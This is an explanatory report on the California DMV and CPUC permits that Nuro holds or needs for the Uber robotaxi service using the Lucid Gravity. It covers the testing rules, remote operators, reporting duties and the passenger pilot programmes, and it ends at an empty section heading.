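# California permits for the Nuro, Uber and Lucid robotaxi

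## The planned robotaxi service and California's two regulators

Uber, the ride-hailing company, plans to start selling rides in driverless cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in the first quarter of 2027. Nuro, a technology company in Mountain View, supplies the driving software. Lucid, an electric-car maker, builds the vehicle, a version of its Gravity SUV with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Uber provides the app and the customers, and Nuro advertises the service as available exclusively on Uber.

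A company needs permits from two state agencies to run a robotaxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an autonomous vehicle may drive on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in autonomous vehicles and charge them. Each agency issues several permits with similar names, and a company can hold some of them without the others. By late November 2026, Nuro had permission to operate Lucid Gravitys with no one in the driver's seat, and to carry passengers with someone in it. It had not announced permission to carry passengers with the driver's seat empty, or to charge fares.

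### From partnership to driverless tests

The three companies announced their programme on 17 July 2025. According to their joint release (Lucid, 2025), Uber aimed to put at least 20,000 of the cars on its platform over six years, and the first launch was planned for 2026 in an American city not yet named. Uber or its fleet partners would own and operate the cars. At the time, one prototype was driving itself around a closed circuit at Nuro's Las Vegas proving ground. Lucid would install the self-driving hardware on its own assembly line, and the software would be added when Uber put each car into service. Nuro took on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle and its operation are acceptably safe.

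Uber also invested in both partners, putting $300 million into Lucid in 2025 and hundreds of millions of dollars into Nuro, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. In April 2026 it raised its total investment in Lucid to $500 million, giving it an 11.5% stake. Electrek (2026) reported that the planned fleet grew at the same time from 20,000 vehicles to at least 35,000.

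Lucid delivered the first test cars to Nuro in September 2025 (Lucid, 2025). On 29 October, Uber named the Bay Area as the service's first market. The cars were on the road by then, but people were driving them manually, according to a Nuro spokesperson cited in Bloomberg Law's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). In December, Nuro began testing the cars in autonomous mode on public roads, with a trained operator supervising each one. Lucid and its partners announced the testing on 5 January 2026 at CES, the Las Vegas electronics show, where they also unveiled the version of the car they planned to manufacture (Lucid, 2026). They still expected to open the service later that year.

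In April 2026 selected Uber employees began to request the cars through the Uber app, with a safety operator behind the wheel. According to The Next Web, the main purpose of these rides was to test pickups and drop-offs, which are among the harder parts of the job for a self-driving taxi. In the same month the DMV issued Nuro's first permit to test the Gravity with no one in the driver's seat. On 7 May, when the employee rides had been running for more than three weeks, the CPUC added a permit to carry passengers free of charge with a safety driver on board. When Nuro announced the second permit, it said that the two together did not authorise paid rides and that the CPUC's permit did not authorise rides without a safety driver.

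On 24 November 2026, about seven months after the DMV gave its permission, the partners announced that they had begun to use it. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the first driverless tests take place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, with a fleet of more than 100 Gravitys that have newer hardware and software than the cars in the earlier phase. The partners plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. Maxwell (2026) writes in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that employees will be among the first to ride in the driverless cars, in the months before the public launch.

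The same announcement put the public launch in the first quarter of 2027. In mid-2026, when Uber and its partners chose Houston as their second market, they still expected the Bay Area service to open before the end of the year, so the date slipped in the second half of 2026. Neither Kothari nor Maxwell reports a reason. The long gap between permit and test suggests that paperwork was not the only thing limiting progress, at least up to November. The new date also depends on the remaining permits arriving in time.

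### What "driverless" and "Level 4" mean

A safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over from the software. Companies also call this person a "safety operator", "vehicle operator" or "test driver". For Nuro's passenger rides, the CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) requires the safety driver to hold a test vehicle operator permit from the DMV. The CPUC calls a service with a safety driver on board "drivered", although the software normally does the driving while the human watches.

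Driverless means that the vehicle has no safety driver, though it may carry passengers. Staff may still monitor or assist it remotely, and the CPUC requires a constant communication link between passengers and these remote operators during driverless pilot rides.

The partners describe Nuro's software as a "Level 4" system, a term from the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from 0, where a human does everything, to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A Level 3 system does the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does all of the driving under the conditions it was designed for, and if something fails, it brings the car to a safe stop without needing a person to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same under any conditions.

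A level on this scale describes what a system is designed to do, not how it performed in tests or what Nuro is permitted to do on California streets. Lucid and its partners used the Level 4 label in July 2025, when the only prototype they reported was driving on a closed track. A Level 4 car is also still Level 4 when it has a safety driver in it.

More depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, which Level 4 does not specify: the places, speeds, times and weather in which the vehicle is designed, and in California approved, to drive itself. The California DMV can set these limits in detail. According to its list of driverless testing permits, updated on 5 November 2026, AutoMo, another developer, may test in five districts of San Francisco at any hour, at up to 35 miles per hour. In Sunnyvale it may drive at up to 45 miles per hour, but only between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. and only north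 of one particular road.

Nuro's driverless approval for the Gravity covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties but not San Francisco, although much of the news coverage placed the new tests "in San Francisco". A drivered testing permit allows a Gravity with a safety driver on any public road in the state.

### Why California has two regulators

The DMV's authority dates from 2012, when California adopted one of the first autonomous vehicle laws in the United States. David Estrada, then Nuro's chief legal officer, described the agency's system as a three-stage process in a blog post that Robotics and Automation News (2021) reprinted in part. A company tests with a safety driver, then tests without one, and then begins commercial operation. The DMV kept that order when it rewrote its regulations in April 2026, but it made a safety case compulsory for every permit, as the law firm Covington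 explained in a client note. Before the agency lets a vehicle out of testing, it must find that the manufacturer has tested enough to show that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The regulations do not define "unreasonable", which gives the DMV considerable discretion.

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the DMV's permits, and the agency ordered them off the road. Maxwell recalls that Uber complied about a week after the cars first appeared.

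The DMV's oversight does not depend on what the car is carrying, because a vehicle that might hit a cyclist is the same hazard with or without a passenger. In December 2020, Nuro received the DMV's first permit to operate autonomous vehicles outside testing. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that the permit was for a paid delivery business, first with converted Toyota Priuses and later with the R2, a small electric delivery vehicle. Nuro could charge for those deliveries without going through the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programmes, because those programmes cover only passenger service.

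The CPUC regulates robotaxis when they carry customers. It already regulated companies that carry people for hire by prior arrangement, which California law calls charter-party carriers, and it built its robotaxi rules on that system. Nuro's passenger permit is therefore a charter-party permit with extra conditions. Many of the ordinary conditions could also apply to a limousine company. The carrier must have liability insurance, keep the CPUC informed of which vehicles are in use, and get an airport's agreement before entering it.

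A robotaxi has no driver to help a sick or frightened passenger. The CPUC therefore requires companies that want to carry people without a safety driver to submit a Passenger Safety Plan explaining how they will protect riders. A vehicle could meet all the DMV's driving requirements and still leave a passenger with no way to get help, and the CPUC is responsible for asking about that risk.

A company can hold a DMV permit without applying to the CPUC, as Nuro did for its deliveries. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* requires a company to hold the corresponding DMV permit before it can carry passengers under the CPUC's programmes. Nuro's passenger permit also states that no car may carry passengers unless the company's DMV testing permit is "currently in full force and effect". If the DMV suspended that permit, Nuro would have to stop its passenger rides, even if the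 CPUC had no complaint about them. The DMV's new regulations of April 2026 did not change the CPUC's requirements.

### The seven permits

The DMV issues three kinds of permit for autonomous vehicles. The CPUC runs four passenger programmes, which differ in whether the car has a safety driver and whether the company may charge fares. The CPUC calls the programmes without fares "pilot" and those with fares "deployment". A company can change programmes without changing the ride much. Until February 2022, Cruise and Waymo could not charge for rides with a safety driver. The CPUC (2022) then moved both robotaxi companies from the pilot to the deployment programme, which allowed them to collect fares for the same kind of service and let strangers share a car.

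The DMV also uses the term "deployment", but for something different. A DMV deployment permit takes a vehicle out of the testing programme and allows its commercial use. To sell rides, the company also needs a CPUC deployment permit. News that a company "has a deployment permit" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which agency issued it and for which vehicle.

| Permit or programme | Safety driver on board? | Passengers? | Fares? | Does Nuro hold it for the Gravity? |
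|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMV drivered testing permit | Yes | Only with a CPUC pilot permit | No | Yes |
| DMV driverless testing permit | No | Only with a CPUC pilot permit | No | Yes, since April 2026 |
| DMV deployment permit | With or without | Only with a CPUC deployment permit | Only with a CPUC deployment permit | Apparently not; its 2020 permit was for delivery vehicles |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, since 7 May 2026 |
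| CPUC Driverless Pilot | No | Yes | No | None announced |
| CPUC Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| CPUC Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Yes | None announced |

The DMV deployment permit is the only entry in the last column that needs interpretation. Nuro is on the DMV's list of companies with permission to deploy, in the version of 5 November 2026, but this is most likely its 2020 delivery permit, still in force, rather than a permit for the Gravity. The entry covers the same two counties as the 2020 permit and names no vehicle, whereas Nuro's entry for driverless testing names the Gravity. Its speed limit is also 35 miles per hour, ten below the limit for the Gravity tests. Electrek took the same view in May 2026, reporting that Nuro still needed a DMV deployment permit and a further CPUC permit before Uber could sell a driverless ride.

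## Testing on public roads with and without a safety driver

Nuro tests the Gravity under two DMV permits, a drivered testing permit for cars with a safety driver and a driverless testing permit for cars without one. California's rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and the DMV could issue driverless permits from 2 April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

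Under the current testing regulations, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* of 28 April 2026, a company can keep a driverless permit only while it also has a valid drivered permit. The California DMV's (2026) lists, updated in October and November, show 26 companies with drivered permits and six with driverless ones.

### What the two permits have in common

The regulations define testing as driving on public roads by the manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees to assess, demonstrate and validate the driving system. Members of the public may ride along, but the company cannot charge them. Both permits last two years.

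The insurance requirement is also the same with or without a safety driver. The company must prove that it could pay $5 million in damages for injury, death or property damage. It can do so with an insurance policy, a surety bond or a certificate of self-insurance.

Before using public roads, the company must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. Nuro did this for the driverless Gravity at its closed course in Las Vegas. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tests covered encounters with pedestrians and violations of right of way, and that Nuro also ran large-scale simulations.

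Applicants for either permit must now describe their safety case to the DMV, which may consult outside experts about it. For a drivered permit, the description includes testing methods, maintenance, cybersecurity and the company's response to a crash. Applicants for a driverless permit must also cover the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse of the car by passengers.

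### What changes when the safety driver leaves

The DMV's regulations call a safety driver a test driver. A test driver must have held a licence for the past three years, have no more than one violation point, never have been at fault in a crash that hurt someone, and have no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. The company must also train its test drivers, including in how to recover from hazardous situations.

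Without a safety driver, Nuro may test only where the DMV has approved, rather than on any public road in the state. An applicant for a driverless permit must certify that its system meets the definition of Level 4 or 5, list the conditions in which the car cannot drive reliably, and explain how the car brings itself to a safe stop when something fails. Before testing, the company must also tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when testing will begin, at what hours it will test, and with how many vehicles.

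The car needs a communication link to the company's staff, and the company must continuously monitor both the car and the link over a network with a backup. The DMV wants to know in advance what the car will do if the link weakens or fails. In its safety case, the company has to state the average and maximum communication delay between the car and the people helping it, and explain how it tested that its operations can tolerate that delay.

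When Nuro received its first driverless permit in 2020, Anita Gore, then the DMV's deputy director of communications, told Techwire that the main distinction between the two permits was "the presence of the safety driver". That is still accurate, but the rules for people who assist the vehicles remotely have become much more detailed.

### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The April 2026 regulations distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time from another location, by steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear. A remote assistant does not drive, but may give the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, set it a new goal, or tell it to come to a safe stop. For example, if a Gravity stopped behind a delivery van, an assistant could tell it that the van was parked, but the software would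 still plan and drive the route around it.

A remote driver needs a DMV permit and a driving record as clean as a test driver's. A remote assistant needs training, company certification for each type of request, and a valid driving licence. The DMV originally proposed permits for both groups, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, but the final rule requires them only for remote drivers.

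Sidley links these rules to a recent US Senate hearing, which revealed that staff outside the United States were supporting American robotaxis. The rules only partly address that concern, because they do not require remote assistants to work in the United States or specify which country must have issued the licence.

Both groups must be able to stop the car in its path and keep it there, and to move it or let others move it when emergency officials ask. A car that someone is driving remotely still counts as driverless under the permit because nobody is in the driver's seat. But a company could not run its whole test fleet by remote control, since it must certify that the cars can drive themselves.

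### Police, firefighters and emergency zones

Because a driverless car has no driver for police and firefighters to talk to, the company must publish a First Responder Interaction Plan. The plan must explain how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to switch that mode off, how to check for passengers, and how to move the car out of the road. It must also explain how to disconnect the electrical power, how to fight a fire, and where rescuers can safely cut into the body. At least ten business days before testing begins, the company must tell the DMV and the local police and fire agencies where to find the plan online. It must also offer them training and must review the plan every year.

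Since 1 July 2026, any company that applies for, renews or changes a driverless permit has had to certify that trained staff answer its dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. An officer standing beside the car must be able to reach those staff just as quickly through a voice device. Nuro obtained its approval for the Gravity before July, so under the rule's wording it would certify this with its next application. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), presents the 30-second standard as a duty of autonomous vehicle companies in general.

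Emergency officials can also close an area to autonomous vehicles by sending an electronic message, which the DMV calls an emergency geofencing directive. Cars inside the area must leave, and no others may enter. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. The regulations set no such deadline for cars to leave the area, which could take longer if a street is blocked. The rule applies to cars with and without safety drivers.

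### Why Nuro is the "manufacturer"

Nuro is on the DMV's lists of testing permit holders, but Uber and Lucid, which builds the Gravity, are not. Nuro is listed because the regulations use "manufacturer" to mean the maker of the autonomous technology. The term also covers a carmaker that builds an autonomous vehicle from new components, and anyone who installs autonomous technology in a vehicle.

Lucid does not appear to qualify, even though it plans to install the self-driving hardware. The California DMV defines an automated driving system as hardware and software together, and the software is added later, so a Gravity that has just left Lucid's factory would not yet be an autonomous vehicle. Lucid is also ruled out for the present tests because the manufacturer that holds the permit must conduct the testing, and Nuro conducts it.

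Nuro has to provide the financial cover, certify the test drivers, file the reports and answer the DMV's questions, even when an Uber employee has ordered the car through Uber's app. If Uber or one of its fleet partners owns the car, that company is an "end user" under the regulations, meaning a registered owner or lessee who is not the manufacturer.

### Incident reports and restrictions

For years, California's best-known measure of autonomous vehicle testing depended on the safety driver. Companies filed an annual count of "disengagements", times when a driver took control because the technology had failed or for another safety reason. The California DMV never intended the counts for comparing companies, as it pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The counts are also of little use for a car with no safety driver to take over.

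The new regulations replace the annual count with monthly reports, some of which differ depending on whether the car has a test driver. For testing with a driver, the company reports each time the driver had to step in because a system failure stopped the car from driving reliably. For driverless testing, it reports each "immobilization", when a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away. That report includes how long the car was stuck and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks.

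Two other monthly reports apply to both kinds of testing. One gives the miles each vehicle drove autonomously. The other lists hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The company must identify what the system was braking for, including cases where it recognised no object. Those cases matter because a car that brakes for nothing can cause a collision behind it.

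In 2020, Nuro had ten days to report a collision to the DMV. Companies now send the DMV the full crash report they prepare for the federal road safety regulator, on the federal timetable. They must also save the sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance when they see an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous enough for priority review.

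The DMV can respond to any of this information without closing a test programme, by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours, or by ordering the company to put a test driver back in the vehicle. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a permit, but it must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. Driving without a safety driver outside the approved operational design domain is also a ground for suspension.

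### From the R2 to the Gravity

The DMV first allowed Nuro to test with safety drivers in 2017. In April 2020, Nuro became the second company, after Waymo, to receive a driverless testing permit. Techwire reported that the permit allowed two R2 delivery vehicles to drive in good weather, at up to 25 miles per hour, on streets with speed limits of up to 35. Nuro planned to begin with free deliveries around Mountain View once California's pandemic stay-at-home order allowed. Its testing programme with safety drivers was much larger, with 38 vehicles and 121 drivers.

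Nuro has since added vehicles and places to that permission. The list that the California DMV (2025) published in March of that year had separate entries for the R2 and the R3, a later delivery vehicle. By November 2026, the R2 was no longer on the list, and the Gravity and the R3 shared one entry.

| Date | Vehicle | Approved places | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | R2 | Parts of nine cities | 25 mph |
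| March 2025 | R2 | Ten cities | 25–35 mph |
| March 2025 | R3 | Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View, Palo Alto | 45 mph |
| November 2026 | Lucid Gravity and R3 | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 45 mph |

The DMV had already let Nuro's R3 drive at 45 miles per hour, the same limit as the Gravity's, at any time of day and in light rain or fog, though only in four cities. The larger changes were the area, which grew to two whole counties, and the vehicle, which is meant for passengers instead of goods.

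News reports give different dates for the Gravity's approval. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* reports that Nuro dates it to April 2026, while Faisal places the permit in May. The public learned of the approval in the first week of May. Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* cited recent DMV documents, and TechCrunch's *Nuro receives driverless testing permit ahead of Uber robotaxi service launch* reported that the DMV confirmed on Tuesday 5 May that it had modified Nuro's six-year-old permit to include the Gravity. The simplest explanation is that the DMV approved the change in April and that the May date is the date of the news.

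The original permit ran until 30 April 2022. If Nuro renewed it every two years, it was due for renewal at the end of April 2026, so the DMV may have handled the renewal and the new vehicle together. Neither Nuro nor the DMV has given this as the reason for the timing.

In May, Nuro spokesperson David Salguero told reporters that driverless testing would begin later in the year, without naming a month, according to Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis*. Meanwhile, Nuro continued to test with safety drivers, day and night, in the Bay Area and Houston.

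### Where the driverless Gravitys may go

According to the DMV's list of 5 November 2026, driverless Gravitys may operate in the two approved counties at any hour, on dry or wet pavement, and in light rain and light to moderate fog.

Palo Alto and the three other cities announced for the new vehicle's first tests are all in Santa Clara County, so the permit covers them. All four are close to Nuro's headquarters and were among the nine cities on the DMV's 2020 permit for Nuro's delivery vehicles.

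The permit's area ends at the northern edge of San Mateo County and does not include San Francisco, although the headline of *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) places the tests there. Gravitys drive in the city with a person in the driver's seat. The Next Web reported in April that Uber employees were riding in them there, and Kothari lists San Francisco and Houston as places where the cars had been testing since January.

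The other limits make the tests less useful. The cars may not exceed 45 miles per hour, which is too slow for free-flowing traffic on Highway 101 or Interstate 280, the freeways that connect these cities, so most trips will have to use slower roads. The cars are also not approved for heavy rain. The Bay Area gets most of its rain between November and March, when the partners want to complete their driverless tests and open to the public.

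Nuro can expand its driverless testing within two approved counties without asking the DMV for a larger area. Santa Clara County includes San Jose, the Bay Area's most populous city, and San Mateo County includes Redwood City and San Mateo. To test without a driver in San Francisco or Oakland, Nuro would have to apply to change its permit. It would also need approval to add a new type of road, raise a vehicle's top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or remove a weather restriction.

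### Did Nuro need 50,000 supervised miles?

The rules of April 2026 introduced minimum mileages for testing. According to the DMV's announcement, a company testing cars or other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test without one, and another 50,000 without one before it can leave the testing programme. The miles count only if the car drives itself, on public roads, throughout the operational design domain for which the company is applying.

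The full regulations apply the 50,000-mile minimum only to an "original" application, from a company without a valid driverless permit. A company that already has one needs 25,000 miles to add a new model or area, an exception that the announcement leaves out. Nuro had held a driverless permit since 2020 and was adding a model, so the 50,000-mile minimum did not apply to it.

The lower figure probably did not apply either. Under the previous rules, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, a company changed its driverless permit by submitting a revised form and paying $70. The new minimum is a condition for submitting an application and did not exist until 28 April, so it could have affected the Gravity only if Nuro applied on or after that day and obtained approval by 5 May. That is very unlikely, because the DMV has ten business days just to tell an applicant whether its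 paperwork is complete.

Nuro may well have driven more than the 25,000-mile minimum. In May, Nuro said its fleet had nearly 100 Gravitys, and 100 cars driving 50 miles a day each would reach 25,000 miles in five days. But the fleet was spread across several states, and only miles driven under the California permit count toward the minimum. The regulations do not require the miles to come from the new model, so Nuro could perhaps also have counted miles from its earlier test cars if they had driven on the same roads.

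A mileage minimum can prove little about safety. Sidley notes that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, and cites research suggesting that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, or even hundreds of billions, to show a safe record on deaths and injuries. A company can complete the required 50,000 miles without a serious crash, whether or not its cars are safer than human drivers. The minimum ensures that the car has had some testing on the roads in question, but the judgement about safety has to rest on the safety case and on what happened during those miles.

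Nuro's testing record is hard to assess from the DMV's announcements. The latest annual figures show more than 9 million test miles for all permit holders combined and don't list Nuro's separately. They also end at 30 November 2025, just before the Gravity's first autonomous tests on public roads, so even the company-level reports for that year would not include any autonomous miles by a Gravity.

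The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the new rules took effect, which means late August 2026 if the DMV counts from the day of adoption. Nuro would then have had to file its first mileage figures in September, and by mid-December it must report the miles for November, when it announced the driverless tests. Until those reports and the matching collision reports are examined, it remains unclear how far the Gravitys have driven themselves in California or how often they have been in collisions.

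## Carrying passengers without charging them

The DMV's testing rules allow members of the public to ride in Nuro's test cars if the ride is free. The CPUC also regulates these free rides. On 31 May 2018, it issued Decision 18-05-043, which created two programmes for them: the Drivered Pilot, for cars with a safety driver, and the Driverless Pilot, for cars without one. Staff at the CPUC (2026) still described that decision as the source of the requirements for free rides when they approved a request from Waymo in August 2026.

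### Why a free ride needs a permit

California's charter-party law covers companies that carry people "for compensation", which seems to leave out free rides. In 2017, General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise argued that the CPUC had no jurisdiction over cars in the DMV's testing programme, partly because the DMV did not let companies charge for rides in them.

The revised draft of the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018), on the agenda for the 31 May meeting, counts a free trip as compensated if the company gets a business benefit from it. The agency took this principle from a 1964 case. Free robotaxi rides benefit a company through rider feedback and publicity for its brand.

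Waymo and several industry groups asked the CPUC to allow fares in the pilots, at least for companies that already held a DMV deployment permit. The CPUC refused. It wanted free rides to set the pilots apart from ordinary transport, so that passengers would be more attentive to the experience and report back on it. The DMV's rules at the time also barred the manufacturer from receiving "compensation" for a test ride, but did not define the word. Uber therefore probably could not have avoided the ban by paying Nuro for each trip on the rider's behalf.

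### What the two pilots require

| | Drivered Pilot | Driverless Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | Drivered testing permit | Driverless testing permit |
| Experience on California roads | 30 days with a safety driver | 30 days without one |
| Fares | No | No |
| Strangers sharing a car | Yes | No |
| Passenger Safety Plan | Not required | Required |
| Recordings of passengers' calls to remote operators | Not required | Kept for one year |

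The 30 days must come after the DMV has issued the relevant permit, and only days of actual operation count. One car is enough if it represents the fleet and its technology. The company signs a statement of when the car started operating, where it drove and for how many hours a day. The CPUC shortened the period after companies objected, apparently from 90 days, which still appears in one table of the 2018 draft.

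The ban on shared rides applies to people who don't know each other. One customer may bring friends, but two separate parties may not book the same driverless car, because the CPUC had not yet worked out how to protect strangers travelling together with no driver present. The 2018 draft allowed sharing in the Drivered Pilot for the same reason: a driver would be there. (The CPUC's 2022 announcement for Cruise and Waymo listed shared rides among the things their deployment permits allowed, which could give the impression that both pilots had banned them.)

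Passengers in either pilot must agree to ride in an autonomous car. According to the CPUC's guidance for applicants (2024), the company must tell them whether the car has a driver, name the pilot programme and show them a photograph of the car. Only adults may book, and children must travel with an adult.

The CPUC added the Passenger Safety Plan to the Driverless Pilot when it created the programmes for paid rides. The plan has to explain, for example, how passengers can contact the company during a ride and how the company will respond to hostile people outside the car. The guidance also suggests, but does not require, covering emergencies in which a passenger cannot call for help, such as a heart attack. In the pilot, CPUC staff receive the plan for information only.

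Remote operators who can drive the car themselves must also meet the CPUC's requirements for drivers, including drug and alcohol testing. San Francisco's transport agencies and airport wanted every remote operator to be in California. The CPUC declined to require this, reasoning that it would have jurisdiction over a car that caused harm in California wherever the person controlling it was.

The CPUC's 2024 guidance allows driverless pilot rides to an airport that has expressly agreed to them. However, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal by Commissioner Matthew Baker dated 4 September, describes such rides as currently prohibited. The discrepancy matters to Nuro because the San Francisco and San José airports are both in the counties where it may test without a driver.

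Baker's proposal would allow airport rides in the Driverless Pilot with the airport's written permission, an updated safety plan and approval from CPUC staff. It would also require companies in that pilot to publish their approved operating areas. Companies would not have to complete another 30 days when the DMV enlarged their area, which would help Nuro if it later added San Francisco. The commissioners could consider the proposal on 8 October 2026 at the earliest, and it has no legal effect unless they approve it.

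Companies in both pilots file quarterly reports on their passenger trips. Under the 2018 draft, the reports would cover the miles driven, the number of people in the car, the time spent waiting between trips, and how many requests for accessible rides, including wheelchair-accessible ones, the company met or turned down. The CPUC adopted new reporting requirements in November 2024, so the list may have changed. Companies must also send the CPUC the collision reports they file with the DMV, even for crashes with no passenger on board.

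### Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit

The CPUC issued Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit on 7 May 2026, and Nuro announced it the next day. Awan (2026) reported in *California approves Nuro for autonomous robotaxi pilot testing* that Nuro was one of five companies in the state with both this permit and a DMV driverless testing permit. The 30-day requirement is unlikely to have delayed the permit. The Gravitys had been driving themselves on public roads with safety drivers since December 2025, so Nuro could probably have met the requirement in January if some of that driving was in California.

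The two permits together do not allow driverless passenger trips. The CPUC permit covers only rides with a safety driver in the car. To carry members of the public without a safety driver, Nuro must also have a Driverless Pilot permit.

Adding that permit would involve less paperwork than a first application, because the CPUC can authorise several programmes under one charter-party permit. Nuro would only need to email the documents specific to autonomous vehicles, and it would pay no new filing fee. Those documents include the Passenger Safety Plan, a map of the operational design domain, the training course for remote operators and the statement about 30 days of driverless operation.

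CPUC staff decide pilot applications without a vote by the commissioners. The guidance sets no deadline for their decision. If driverless testing began around the announcement on 24 November 2026, Nuro could complete the 30 days around 24 December.

### Uber employees with a safety driver

Uber employees began hailing Gravitys with safety drivers in April 2026, before Nuro had its CPUC permit. Electrek's *Uber begins early test rides of Lucid Gravity robotaxis* reported that the employees were giving feedback on the experience. These rides looked much like a passenger service, which the CPUC tells companies not to start without a permit. Penalties for starting without one include fines, impounded vehicles and imprisonment.

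The rides could still be lawful because the CPUC requires a pilot permit only for carrying "members of the public". The CPUC's guidance defines them as people who are not "employees, contractors, or designees" of the manufacturer. The CPUC's *Application Instructions and Information* (2018) already used this definition.

Nuro is the manufacturer for this purpose, so its own staff can ride in its test cars without a CPUC permit. Uber's employees do not work for Nuro, and working for one of Nuro's business partners does not make someone Nuro's contractor. Uber's employees could therefore ride without a CPUC permit only as Nuro's "designees", a term the guidance does not define.

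Read broadly, a designee is anyone Nuro chooses to take part in its tests. The DMV's regulations somewhat support this reading, since they describe testing as work that employees, contractors and designees do to assess and validate the driving system. Uber employees who try out pickups and report problems fit that description reasonably well.

The broad reading is hard to reconcile with the CPUC's 2018 draft, which requires a permit even for carrying journalists and potential investors, whom companies usually also choose. The draft also counts rider feedback among the benefits that bring free rides under the CPUC's authority, so riders hardly stop being members of the public because they give feedback. If a company could make any passenger a designee just by selecting them, it would never need a pilot permit.

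Transport Topics reported in 2018, the programme's first year, that companies with only a DMV testing permit were "restricted to carrying employees and contractors". The lack of any mention of designees suggests that the practice was narrower than the rule, but the wording may just be a journalist's shorthand.

The most likely explanation for the April rides is that Nuro treated the selected Uber employees as its designees. Nuro mentioned the rides in the press release about its new permit, so it evidently did not consider them a violation, but the release gives no legal basis for them. The CPUC's guidance and the 2018 draft do not settle whether Nuro was right. For rides with a safety driver, the question has not mattered since 7 May, because the Drivered Pilot permit covers Uber employees whether or not they count as members of the public.

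### Uber employees without a safety driver

Uber employees are due to ride in the driverless Gravitys before the public launch. The DMV's driverless testing permit is enough if these employees count as Nuro's designees, but if they count as members of the public, Nuro needs a Driverless Pilot permit before carrying any of them.

Zoox, another robotaxi developer, offers a partial precedent. In 2023 it began running a driverless shuttle for its employees in Foster City, in a vehicle it had designed without driver controls. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that Zoox was carrying employees first to comply with its DMV permit, and that it needed further government clearances before carrying the general public. In a separate request to the CPUC, Zoox said it planned to use its 2023 robotaxi for its first operations under a Driverless Pilot permit. Zoox therefore seems to have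 thought that it could carry staff under the DMV permit alone but needed the CPUC permit to carry other riders.

But the Foster City passengers worked for Zoox, the manufacturer, so they were plainly outside the CPUC's definition of the public, and Zoox did not have to classify anyone as a designee. The equivalent for the Gravity would be a shuttle for Nuro's employees, so the precedent does not show that Uber's employees may ride on the same terms.

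Whether an Uber employee counts as a designee may depend largely on what the employee is doing in the car. In the DMV rules that the 2018 draft summarises, designees do jobs for the manufacturer, such as acting as the test driver or monitoring how the car drives. An Uber employee whom Nuro had assigned to evaluate a series of trips would be in a similar position. The case is weaker for an employee who takes a Gravity home from the office, even if both order the car through the same app.

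Whether Uber's employees are designees also affects how well the rules protect the passenger, who may be alone in the car. If they are, the CPUC's requirements for consent, recorded calls and a Passenger Safety Plan do not apply to their rides, and the trips need not appear in the quarterly reports. The DMV's testing requirements, including the communication link and constant monitoring, would still apply.

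The rules do not make clear whether Uber's employees count as designees. Nuro could avoid the problem by carrying only its own employees until it has a Driverless Pilot permit. It could also ask the CPUC, whose staff answer procedural questions from applicants but do not give substantive feedback before a formal application.

Nuro has not announced a Driverless Pilot permit, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has applied. Pilot applications go to CPUC staff without the public notice and comment period required when a company first applies to charge for driverless rides. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo and Zoox as holders of Driverless Pilot permits, but the table is out of date and omits Nuro's Drivered Pilot permit, so it cannot show that Nuro lacks a driverless one.

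### Invited members of the public

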